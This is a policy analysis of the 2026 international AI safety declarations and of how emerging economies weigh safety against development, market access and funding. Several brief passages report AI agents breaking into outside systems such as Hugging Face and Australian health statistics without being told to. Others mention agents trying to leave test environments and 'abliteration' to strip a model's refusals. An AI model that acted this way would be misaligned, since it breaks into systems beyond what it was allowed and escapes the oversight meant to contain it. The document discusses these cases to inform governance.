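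Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down a model's operations, including during training and internal use. This would have covered the Hugging Face breach, which happened before any customer was involved. But the commitment covers only operations "within their control". If a hospital in Manama downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own server, the developer cannot shut it down. For such models, the developers only acknowledge the risk that somebody will remove the safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", altering a model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. They want to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. Poorer countries have an interest in both aims, because open-weight models can be a cheap way to build a local service.

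Suppose an agent under test in California gets into Sierra Leone's civil registry. The company has promised to have a way of shutting the agent down, but not to tell Sierra Leone's government by any deadline, since the signers only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". If Sierra Leone has to rebuild the registry, it can cite the clause on large-scale damage, which mentions cross-border harm. But in that clause governments only recognise a need for clearer law, which is meant to protect the people affected and give AI companies legal certainty. Two weeks later, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, asked for much firmer terms on liability and shut-off.

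The version that the Prime Minister of Canada published calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version adds "verification" to the list, as does the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Verification means checking that others have done what they promised, and a government that can't inspect a laboratory needs somebody to do this on its behalf. None of the commitments that follow in the text assigns this task to anyone. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc, who also points out that the text sets no shared limits on risk.

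### From six state signers to eighteen

On 10 November the Government of the Netherlands published a list of nine governments that had signed: the first six, including Bahrain, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. On 23 November Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to the UN News report *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026), which doesn't list their names. Half of the 18 government signers are therefore unidentified, and Bahrain and Sierra Leone are the only emerging economies whose signatures are confirmed.

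Both countries have small populations, but Bahrain is a rich Gulf state that had also signed the September Call, while Sierra Leone is one of the world's poorest countries and had not. The other six emerging economies that signed in September were not on the Dutch list, though some may be among the nine later signers. A government could easily have missed the first day without objecting to the declaration, because it came out of a meeting of about 50 people and stayed open to new signers afterwards.

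The larger gap is among the countries and companies that build frontier AI. Stanciuc reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States didn't sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to the same report, and no Chinese company appears on the published lists. The developers' promises in the Paris Call therefore don't cover a Chinese or Google model used in Freetown.

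### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the United Nations held their Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Global Issues described the aim beforehand as closing the gap between accelerating risks and many countries' capacity to deal with them. More than 250 representatives of government bodies, technology companies, AI safety institutions, universities and civil society attended, according to the Chinese news agency report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke by video.

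The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The non-binding document urges governments, the private sector, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mottley reported that participants had also asked for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, shared pools of processors, and support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

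That initiative was probably the Finland–Norway Call. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Call. Barbados did not sign the Call at its launch, so its prime minister was passing on support for a text that her government had apparently not yet signed.

Neither Xinhua nor 谭 mentions governments signing the Bridgetown Call or voting on it. The organisers most likely issued it in the name of the meeting. If so, it has less political weight than the September Call, because no president or minister can be held to a signature. Some participants came from companies and universities, and they can't commit a state to anything. Reports that "countries agreed" in Bridgetown would therefore overstate what happened.

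谭 reports that Mottley linked safety to capacity by arguing that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that can't understand and regulate AI systems can't protect its people. This is persuasive for harms that local engineers could find, such as bad medical advice in Barbadian Creole, but less so for loss of control, where Barbados needs information and a say in what the developer does more than processors.

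She also said that small states often don't get to give their views on rules that affect them, according to allAfrica. This helps explain why Barbados wanted to host a summit, and perhaps why it chose the United Nations as its partner. Every member state has a seat at the UN, whereas the organisers of the Finnish, Norwegian and French texts could decide whom to approach.

### The framework Guterres asked for

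At the close of the summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. allAfrica lists what he wanted in it:

- safety measures that all countries would share
- similar methods of testing
- standards and safeguards that are clear
- a minimum of transparency
- outside evaluation and oversight of the most advanced models
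- help for every country in carrying all this out

Common testing would let governments use each other's results. At present, officials in Accra might read that a model passed a safety test in London without knowing which failures the testers looked for or what they counted as a pass. 谭 reports that Guterres asked for comparable evaluations and shared terminology, while accepting that no single approach to managing AI risk would suit every country. Guterres also wanted countries to get better at testing whether AI systems work safely in local conditions.

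Xinhua reports that transparency would include near misses as well as serious incidents, so that countries could learn from one another. A near miss might be an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed. Nobody outside the company would normally hear of it, since there would be no victim to complain. A report of one might be the most useful warning a small country could get, because it would arrive before any damage was done.

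It is not yet clear whom the framework would bind. Oversight of advanced models would place obligations on the companies that build them and, in practice, on the governments that can order those companies to cooperate. Support for every country would depend on whoever paid for it, and Guterres has separately proposed a global fund for capacity building. His list doesn't specify whether the result should be a treaty, voluntary standards or something in between. A treaty would do little about American laboratories unless the United States ratified it, and in New Delhi the White House had rejected global governance of AI outright.

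Guterres wanted the framework within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua. That deadline is ambitious, because member states have not begun to discuss the text. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, five weeks after making the request, so his successor will decide how hard to press for it.

Guterres argued that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because the whole world is represented there. But he admitted that the UN and other post-war institutions are poorly equipped for a shift of power from states to a few companies and individuals. He also said that AI models can't evolve faster than the capacity to control their safety. Like Støre's remark in September, this was one speaker's view about pace, and Guterres's six elements don't include a duty to slow down.

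### What a signature costs and what it brings

None of the published clauses requires a signer to pay a fee, send a yearly report or submit to inspection. For most emerging economies, the largest foreseeable cost is staff. A government that took the Paris Call seriously would need an authority to recognise safety standards, a channel for whistleblowers and someone to attend the technical meetings. In Sierra Leone, this work might fall to the two or three officials who already handle data protection and telecoms. The Call sets no deadlines, so a government could also take no action for a while without breaching it.

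The United Arab Emirates took on somewhat more than Bahrain and Kenya when it signed in September. Some Emirati organisations train large models, and if one of these models reached the frontier, it would be subject to the mandatory tests the government had asked for. Bahrain and Kenya have no such prospect in the near future. The Emirati signature is therefore better evidence that the government wants testing, although it may also have expected its models to stay below the frontier, or expected no one to enforce the request.

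Signing could also annoy Washington, which signed neither the September Call nor the Paris Call, and a government that hopes to buy American chips might weigh that risk. The Emirates, which needs such chips for its data centres, still signed the September Call, and Bessent's presence in Paris suggests that the American government did not regard the meeting as hostile. Any loss of access to models would come later, if developers responded to stricter rules by releasing their models in small markets last.

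The benefits are harder to identify because many don't depend on signing. If developers disclose the risks of their models, officials in Lagos can read the disclosures as easily as officials in Freetown. The repository of test methods is also supposed to be public. A government could reasonably let others sign and then use whatever they publish. This may explain some of the absences, though no government is known to have given it as a reason.

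Signers of the Paris Call are more likely to benefit from information that isn't made public. The Call mentions rapid alerts about serious incidents, and governments and companies will probably share the sensitive details with only a small group. The text doesn't define this group as the signers, but a country that has signed has a better case for being included. It also has a better case for helping to draft the common testing framework. If no Africans take part, the drafters may well produce a framework that tests whether models help with bioweapons in English but not in Krio, the language most Sierra Leoneans speak.

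The largest possible gain depends on Macron's suggestion to the Bridgetown summit, reported by allAfrica, that access to markets should be conditional on agreeing to the Paris Call's principles. Sierra Leone couldn't achieve much by imposing this condition alone, since shutting out a developer would hurt its own users more than the company. If Japan, Britain and France imposed it too, Google and Meta would have a strong commercial reason to sign, and Sierra Leone would benefit from promises it could never have extracted by itself. The Paris Call doesn't oblige its richer signers to impose such a condition.

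## Development gains against safety: the arguments

Every signer of a joint text such as the Paris Call endorses the same reasons, so a government's own statements are a better guide to how it weighs safety against development. In late September 2026, nearly all governments spoke in the General Assembly's annual debate in New York, and some also spoke at the Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September. The speakers from emerging economies differed mainly over what they would lose through delay and who would write the rules.

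### What governments said in New York

Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the UN General Assembly on 24 September, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He was delivering President Bola Tinubu's speech, which Premium Times published as *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026). In the two paragraphs on AI, Tinubu compares it to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. He attributes much of the anxiety about AI to distrust and invites the world to work with Nigeria's young people. He doesn't mention testing, standards or a slowdown in that passage, so it isn't clear which safety measures, if any, he would call paranoid. The knife is a fair comparison for misuse but a poor one for loss of control, because a knife does nothing until somebody picks it up, while OpenAI's agents broke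 into Hugging Face without being told to.

The day before, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had promised not to regulate AI in advance and offered tax benefits and limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents, according to CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026). He said Argentina had the minerals, energy and talent to become the most competitive place in the world to develop AI, and that the technology called for prudence but not fear.

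Limited liability, an ordinary feature of company law, means that a company's owners can lose only what they put into it. But Milei's government also wants to create a type of company that needs no employees. Suppose AI agents running such a company, which has $10,000 in assets, wipe a hospital's records and cause a $1 million loss. The hospital would bear nearly all of it. Civil society groups that oppose the bill say it could let companies escape responsibility for what their technology does.

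Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took a middle position at the Security Council. He said the foremost priority was human control at every stage of AI's design and use, including limits on the speed and nature of future capabilities (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). That is closer to endorsing pacing than anything in the Finland–Norway Call. But he added a condition: "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026).

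Much of Pakistan's concern about safety is military. Dar asked for measures of restraint because AI leaves commanders less time to decide and makes miscalculation more likely. Two months later Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and a nuclear-armed neighbour, told the Council that decisions about nuclear weapons must stay under human control, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026).

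India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" on 26 September. He meant that each country should choose its own AI models and how to use them, without having to follow the same route as others, according to IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026). He also warned that misuse of AI could worsen bias, and said that a technology of hope had become a source of anxiety as well. Earlier that week, he chaired a meeting of Global South countries and told them that AI must not create new divides, Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026) reports.

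The Democratic Republic of Congo, South Africa and Bangladesh spoke more about what they lacked. Jahangir and Hendrix quote the Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka: "The digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide." She backed a UN fund for capacity building and pointed to her country's cobalt, a mineral needed for AI infrastructure. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News, covers a speech to the Security Council by her foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner. Wagner said that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing.

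South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules". Like Suminwa, he linked this to minerals, which he wants African countries to process at home rather than export raw. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. None of the three asked for weaker safety rules in the remarks that Jahangir and Hendrix and Reuters quote, and South Africa's president had just signed the Finland–Norway Call.

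Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, said the Global South could not become merely a destination for data centres while others made the decisions, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). Data centres use water, electricity and land, and he objected to developing countries supplying these while most of the profits went elsewhere.

Of these governments, only Argentina's promised less regulation as a policy. A handful of speeches can't represent the 128 that mentioned AI, and Jahangir and Hendrix presumably picked statements that took a clear position. Still, the selection includes the two governments most often cited as opponents of safety rules, and Nigeria objected to the fearful mood around AI rather than to safety rules. A government can think fears about AI are exaggerated and still want a chatbot tested before clinics use it.

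### Delay and its cost to poor countries

Tinubu and Milei both imply that poor countries have most to lose from caution, though neither sets the argument out in steps. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. AI will bring large gains in areas such as health, schooling and farming.
2. The same gain is worth more where doctors, teachers and capital are scarce.
3. Safety rules delay the gain.
4. The delay costs more than the harm it prevents.

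The gains from AI are more valuable where expertise is scarce. A diagnostic tool that saves a specialist in Buenos Aires ten minutes might be the only specialist advice available in a rural district of Kebbi State, in north-western Nigeria. If it arrives a year late, some people in Kebbi will die of illnesses that the tool would have caught. Nobody will record these as deaths from regulation, whereas an AI accident would make the news. A government that counts only visible harm will therefore tend to be too cautious.

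The size of the gains is much less certain. Reuters reports an IMF estimate that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade "under the right conditions", which the article does not list. An economy growing at 4% a year gains that much in one year. The same article cites the World Bank's much more optimistic view that AI could let developing countries achieve a century's worth of development in a decade if they fix the gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills.

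That condition weakens the claim that safety rules delay the gain. If Kebbi's clinics have no reliable power, a test that delays a new model in California for three months does not harm their patients, because the clinics could not have used the model anyway. Tinubu called inadequate financing one of the greatest obstacles to development, since many governments spend on debt what they could spend on schools and hospitals. Debt also limits what they can do about AI. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that most have little money for costly AI industrial policies. Their achievable opportunity is to adopt the technology, by governing better and creating conditions in which businesses can use it productively.

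The strength of the argument from delay also depends on the kind of rule. A rule that requires companies to test the next frontier model leaves existing models in use, and open-weight models that people have already downloaded will keep running regardless. But a licensing law that makes every hospital wait for approval before it uses any chatbot delays the uses on Tinubu's list. The argument is therefore fairly strong against broad licensing at home and much weaker against tests of frontier models abroad, a difference that governments overlook when they reject both with the same words.

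### What a year's delay would have to achieve

The IMF figure of 4% over ten years comes to roughly 0.4% of output a year if the gain builds up evenly. Suppose also that it stops growing after the tenth year. A safety measure that delayed the whole gain by a year would then leave the region's output roughly 0.4% lower in each of the ten years.

Suppose also that the measure makes a serious AI incident less likely, and that one incident would cost 8% of a year's output. The measure breaks even when

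reduction in the yearly chance of an incident × 8% = 0.4%.

The measure therefore has to cut the annual chance of an incident by 0.4 ÷ 8 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If that chance was 7%, the measure would have to bring it down to 2% and keep it there for the whole decade. If it was already below 5%, no measure with this cost could pay for itself.

Slowing only frontier development should cost less, because existing models would stay in use. If the slowdown affected a fifth of the gain, the yearly loss would be 0.08% of output, and a reduction of 1 percentage point would be enough. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger incident.

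| Cost of one incident, as a share of a year's output | Yearly reduction needed if the whole gain is a year late | Yearly reduction needed if a fifth of it is a year late |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 16.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 8% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 40% | 1 point | 0.2 points |

The smallest incident in the table matches a real one, a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies that cost Costa Rica about 2.4% of its yearly output, according to *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025). The 8% figure is invented and more than three times as large. If a year's delay to all AI only prevented another attack like Costa Rica's, the country would lose far more than it saved. Even a year's delay to frontier AI alone would need to prevent one such attack every 30 years to break even.

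None of the 2026 calls asked for a year's delay, however. The Finland–Norway Call asks for tests before release, which might take three months. Delaying a fifth of the gain by three months would cost 0.02% of output a year. The delay would break even if it cut the yearly chance of an incident costing 8% of output by a quarter of a percentage point.

These results depend heavily on a few assumptions, and some of them are shaky:

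- The IMF estimate may be far too low. If a century of development means growth of 2% a year for a hundred years, the World Bank's version would raise incomes about sevenfold in ten years. A year's delay would then cost roughly a sixth of output, and avoiding an 8% incident could not justify it even if the incident was otherwise certain to happen every year.
- The share of a fifth is a guess. It may be too low, because developers often turn this year's frontier abilities into next year's cheap models, so a pause at the top would eventually reach the cheap models too.
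- The protection has to last as long as the loss. If the delay made the world safer only during the year of the delay, the reduction needed for an 8% incident would be ten times as large: 50 points if the whole gain was late, and 10 points if a fifth was.
- The sum counts output and ignores deaths, both from incidents and from late medical tools. It also treats a certain loss of 0.4% as equal to a one-in-twenty chance of losing 8%. A country without savings or insurance should probably fear the large loss more, which would lower the reduction it needs.

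A finance minister can't settle the question this way because no one has a reliable estimate of how much pacing would reduce the yearly chance of a serious incident. But the minister can ask which part of the country's gain a proposed rule would delay, and for how long. The result differs by a factor of twenty between the one-year delay to everything and the three-month test at the frontier.

### Safety rules and gatekeeping

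Dar's warning about gatekeeping concerns power more than growth. He told the Security Council that the gap between countries would widen if a few set the pace at the frontier while restrictions held the rest back. Safety policy could then become a means of "technological exclusion". Pakistan's suspicion predates the debate about pacing. In September 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told another UN meeting on AI that the technology must not become a "technological monopoly", as Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* reports.

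The argument is first that tests, documentation and audits cost much the same whether a company has ten customers or a billion. At $5 million per model, they would barely affect OpenAI but would close a start-up in Lahore. Second, the countries and companies that are ahead have the experts, so they will write the tests and will probably choose ones their own models pass. A government that fails to qualify today will find it harder to qualify later, because its engineers will have had less practice. The rule therefore keeps the current leaders ahead, even if the people who wrote it sincerely wanted safety. American limits on advanced chip sales have already shown governments that access to the technology can depend on a decision in Washington.

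India's claim to a national right rests on similar reasoning, but India has more at stake because it has its own developers. The claim is compatible with safety rules. George's *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’* (2025), India's official statement to the Security Council a year earlier, repeats Prime Minister Modi's call for standards that address risks and build trust. India could consistently require its own developers to run the same tests that Anthropic runs. The conflict would begin if an Indian model failed a test and someone outside India said it must not be released. Jaishankar's principle implies that India would decide. If the same principle applied to every country, all governments, including those India trusts less, could let their own developers release any model.

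A good reply to the argument about compliance costs is that a rule can apply only above a certain level of capability, so that a company pays for tests only once its model is powerful enough to be dangerous. No start-up in Lahore is near that level, and the companies that are can easily afford the tests. Such a rule would leave followers alone, at least until they catch up.

Pacing could even help emerging economies catch up, because the gap would shrink if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google slowed down while developers in India and the Emirates carried on. Dar warns of a pace chosen by a few and restrictions that hold others back, but the damage comes from the restrictions. A government that fears exclusion should therefore judge a safety proposal by whether it limits access to chips, models or knowledge. The Finland–Norway Call contains no such limits.

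But the companies' leaders do support common rules. Xinhua reports that at the Council, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for shared standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for systems that would let states evaluate frontier models. This could support the suspicion, since companies have an obvious reason to want a test they expect to pass. However, Altman also said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe, and a test on those terms would threaten OpenAI more than it would developers in Lahore.

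The United States is the country best placed to use safety rules to keep others out of AI, but its government doesn't want global rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, 谭 reports. He also said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. This is some evidence against the idea that international safety rules are an American scheme to keep others out, though it is weaker than it looks because Washington may prefer rules that it controls alone.

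Milei makes the argument against governments. He told the Assembly that when the state controls innovation in AI, a group of people gains "the power to limit what everyone else can create", according to Jahangir and Hendrix. But a few companies had acquired most of the world's computing power by 2025 without the help of any global safety rule, and leaving AI unregulated would not obviously reduce their control. Milei also doesn't seem to want power to be widely spread. In the same speech he said the West must lead the development of AI so that it fits Western values, which is close to the concentration that Pakistan and DR Congo complain about.

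Dar proposes taking the decisions in open forums under the United Nations, where every state can take part. This would address the complaint about who writes the rules, but it would probably make the process slower. Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council that states should decide on controls at the national level and that any dialogue must rest on consensus. Under that principle, a single government could block a common test. Poorer countries would have a seat and a vote, but the body might take years to agree on anything while frontier AI continued to advance.

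### Safety as a condition of adoption

Wiaterek and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution before the New Delhi summit, argue that countries do not have to choose between development and safety. In their view, people adopt a technology when they believe it will work without hurting them, and investors want stable, predictable rules. Safety measures give both groups confidence. Failures are expensive and destroy that confidence, so spending on safety should increase the use of AI over time. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, made a similar claim at the Security Council, saying that countries would get AI's great benefits only once regulation was in place.

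Their main example is M-PESA, the Kenyan service that lets people send money by mobile phone. They credit its spread to the institutions behind it and to strong security, which reassured users. Security surely helped, but M-PESA also met a need that banks had ignored, so the case can't show how much of its success was due to safety. Kenya's central bank let the service start in 2007, four years before parliament passed a law on payment systems. The fairer reading is that a regulator watched a new service closely and wrote the law when it knew more, though Milei could use the case as an example of not regulating in advance.

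Some advocates of early safety work cite the Bataan nuclear power station in the Philippines as a warning. It cost over $2 billion and never produced power, which they blame on a failure to consider local risks, such as environmental hazards and a shortage of engineers. They contrast it with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which includes safety standards in the training and infrastructure it helps countries to build. A sceptic would say that safety objections kept a finished plant idle while Filipinos went on paying for it. Both readings support checking early. If a health ministry tests a chatbot before signing a national contract and finds that it fails in Tagalog, the ministry loses a few weeks, but finding out afterwards could mean losing the whole contract.

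The ransomware attack on Costa Rica shows the damage that neglect can cause, though ordinary criminals carried it out and ordinary security measures, such as backups and software updates, might have limited it. Countries need those measures whatever they think of frontier AI. Wiaterek and colleagues expect AI to make such attacks more frequent and severe, which would make the same measures more valuable.

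The part about investors is harder to test. Milei is betting that low taxes and light rules will attract companies. AS/COA's *What Argentina Needs to Fulfill its AI Ambitions*, by Soledad Guilera, replies that investors and consumers need a different kind of promise. She may be right about a bank in Córdoba that wants to know who pays if its AI agent empties an account. A company looking for somewhere to run risky agents with little liability might prefer Milei's offer. Spending by either would count as investment, so a rise in the total would not show who was right.

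The argument therefore works best for safety measures close to the user, such as security, testing in local languages and a way to complain. It is a much weaker reason for Kenya to care how a laboratory in San Francisco contains its unreleased agents, because a Kenyan shopkeeper's trust in a payment app doesn't depend on that unless something goes wrong.

### What public trust can explain

Wiaterek and colleagues also say that public trust in AI is already high in what they call the Global Majority, because people there see its benefits. They give no figure, sample or date, so their claim is weak evidence about opinion in any one country. If true, it weakens their argument, because people who already trust AI don't need safety rules to persuade them to use it.

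High trust would still be a reason for safety rules, though a different one. A patient who trusts a chatbot is less likely to check the dose with a nurse than one who doubts it. When people trust a product more than its reliability warrants, its errors do more harm, so a ministry has more reason to test it before people rely on it.

Nigerians' optimism about AI may only partly explain their government's optimism. A leader whose voters expect good things from AI certainly loses little support by mocking paranoia. But people can trust a technology and still want inspectors to check it, as most airline passengers do, so a poll that asks only about trust doesn't measure whether the public wants fewer rules. Online surveys in poorer countries also miss the people who are offline, who make up most of DR Congo's population and are the people Suminwa was speaking about.

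The audience in New York also matters. Milei's mention of tax benefits was aimed at companies, and Suminwa's mention of cobalt at the countries that buy it. A government's need for investment, its debts and what it can bargain with probably influenced these speeches more than public opinion did.

### Risks that cross borders

The Security Council heard the opposite argument, that countries without laboratories need frontier safety most. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, described AI that works beyond human control as a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The reasoning is that an escaped agent or an engineered virus can do harm far from the laboratory where it began, and a country with few security experts and crowded hospitals would take longer to notice and recover.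 Because such a country has no power over the laboratory, it can't reduce the risk by itself and should want rules that bind those who can.

Both known cases in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems fit the claim that harm from AI crosses borders. Australia had no part in building the agent that got into its health statistics. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, told the Assembly that national laws alone could not regulate a technology that crosses every border. A few paragraphs after dismissing paranoia in Nigeria's speech, even Tinubu said that no nation could fully secure itself against dangers from abroad, and that cyberattacks exploit the gaps between countries' responses.

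There is less evidence that weak institutions suffer most, since the known breaches were in rich economies. A poor country may even be harder to damage in this way, because it has less online and paper registers, such as those in Kasaï, cannot be hacked. This protection fades as a country develops, because the digital identity systems, payment services and health records that would produce the IMF's 4% are also systems that an agent could break into.

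A country can be exposed to biological risk from AI even if it has few computers. France told the Council that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in biology and chemistry as well as in computing. If somebody used a model to help make a dangerous virus, the virus could reach Kinshasa by plane, and Kinshasa, which has few intensive-care beds, would suffer more than Paris. No such attack is on record, so this part of the argument rests on the models' capabilities and the limits of health systems.

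A more practical objection is that small states have little influence over AI safety, even if they have a strong interest in it. Even if Belize has more to lose, relative to its size, than Germany, its signature won't make OpenAI contain its agents better. An official who spends a month on frontier risk also isn't spending it on the fraud and faulty software that already affect Belizeans, which is a serious loss for a ministry with five people. This suggests that small states should put their effort into requests that take little work to make and would be valuable if granted.

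At the Council, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman proposed secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could learn of new threats. To take part, Belize would need a telephone number and a competent person to answer it, which would cost far less than a laboratory. But Belize would benefit only if the channels included it, and Altman did not say which governments he meant.

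The argument about shared risk also supports the one about gatekeeping. If everyone is exposed to a failure in frontier AI, everyone has a claim to take part in decisions about it. Dar connected the two arguments at the Council, saying that all countries would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so the decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

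## Access to models, computing power and money as a condition

Many governments without frontier laboratories offer political support for common safety rules in return for the means to use and check AI. By late November 2026 they had a proposed UN fund with a target of $3 billion, an idea for shared processors and several African initiatives, but little money that donors were known to have committed. In June the United States had also shown that it could quickly withdraw access.

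### What the governments ask for

Bangladesh and DR Congo between them asked the General Assembly in September for technology, training, affordable access and a UN fund. Xinhua reports that in Bridgetown, Mottley wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

These requests would achieve different things. A cheap subscription lets a clinic use a model, and a few hundred processors let a university adapt an open-weight one. Neither lets an official inspect a closed model, because the developer keeps the model's parameters private. The UN's scientific panel warned in June that poorer nations might be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on, according to The Next Web (2026).

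Experts at an Oxford workshop developed some of these requests further in *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). They propose that India give partner countries compute credits, meaning free hours on its public supercomputers. They also suggest patent pools, in which several owners license their inventions together. Such pools helped to spread life-saving medicines, but they would probably do less for AI. A factory licensed to use a drug's patent can often make the drug, whereas an AI developer in Dhaka mostly lacks chips, data and trained parameters. The experts also wanted the New Delhi declaration to commit its signatories to open-weight models, but the governments only took note of a charter on access.

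Access is not always a strict condition for safety commitments. Kenya and South Africa signed the Finland–Norway Call without waiting for chips or money, and the Call has no clause that releases them from their commitments if help never comes. Guterres doesn't treat access and safety as a trade. allAfrica (2026) reports that in Geneva in July he asked for secure access for developing countries and argued that if countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology". On this view, a Ghanaian hospital needs an agreed way of testing a model as much as it needs the model itself.

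### The proposed UN fund

In 2024 the General Assembly asked the secretary-general for "innovative voluntary financing options" and, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, stressed private and philanthropic money. Governments would therefore not have to pay into the fund.

In July 2025, Guterres delivered the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). It sorts countries into five levels, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". Countries at the lowest level have unreliable electricity and internet connections, little usable data and few officials who understand AI. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, compared with 59% of all UN members.

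The fund would start with countries at the bottom two levels, where private lenders seldom lend. It would pay for a minimum of skills, computing power, data and reusable models, along with a national strategy and participation in international work. Guterres estimated that $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries up one level in two to four years. In New Delhi in February 2026, he named $3 billion as the target and said it was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News (2026).

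Each country's share of the fund would be small. The UN counts 92 vulnerable states (the least developed, the landlocked and the small islands). If they split $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million, or $8 million to $16 million a year. Assuming an advanced chip costs $30,000, a country's full share would buy about 1,100 chips, with nothing left for electricity or staff. The whole fund would buy 100,000, about a third of Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

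But $8 million a year would pay for a lot of testing. It could employ 100 specialists at $40,000 each and leave half the money for equipment and data. It is uncertain whether any of it would go to testing, because the design mentions "safe experimentation" but doesn't list safety testing as a separate part of the minimum.

The design could make the exchange concrete by paying countries in instalments as they reach agreed milestones, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. For example, a second instalment could depend on having a team that tests medical chatbots. The Global Fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, nearly $3 billion a year on average, so rich countries can pay for something on this scale when they want to.

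Guterres also looked for money beyond ordinary donations:

- Technology companies could give between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $3 billion, they would have to apply the higher rate to $6 trillion of transactions or the lower one to $30 trillion.
- Donors could make binding pledges over many years, against which the fund would sell bonds. Vaccine bonds work this way. They deliver the money sooner, but donors still have to pay it.
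- Creditors could cancel debts if the borrower spends the equivalent on AI. A finance minister would still have to find the money, though it would stay in the country.

The precedent for the transaction scheme is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. At that rate, the AI fund would need 23 years to reach its target. France collects its ticket charge by law, whereas a technology company could stop donating after a bad quarter.

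According to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that he would soon present recommendations for the fund. On 23 November he still called it a proposal, according to allAfrica (2026). He has had more success with contributions in kind. By July, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity building. These centres may train officials well, but nominating them doesn't give a ministry in Malawi any money to spend.

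### Shared processors and African funds

Participants in the Bridgetown summit proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies together provide countries with a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Xinhua's account of the proposal includes no funding amount or named donors.

Pooling computing power makes sense for small states. Suppose ten Caribbean islands each need 100 processors for a tenth of the year. If each bought its own, they would need 1,000 in total and leave them idle most of the time, but by taking turns they could manage with 100. They would have to agree on who goes first after a hurricane, and somebody would have to pay for electricity and replace the chips every few years.

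A pool of this kind could adapt an open-weight model to Barbadian Creole or test how the model answers medical questions, but it couldn't train a frontier model or run a closed one. It also wouldn't end dependence on the US government if the chips were American and needed an export licence.

The sums announced for Africa are larger. In April 2025 a summit in Kigali resolved to set up a $60 billion fund. The UN's report cites this fund and cautions that several such announcements came without clear sources of money. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched their AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026, and in October a delegation went to Abidjan to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). Whitehead's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (2026) reports that the initiative will start with five countries. A month later the bank's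 former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion effort, according to Whitehead's *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (2026).

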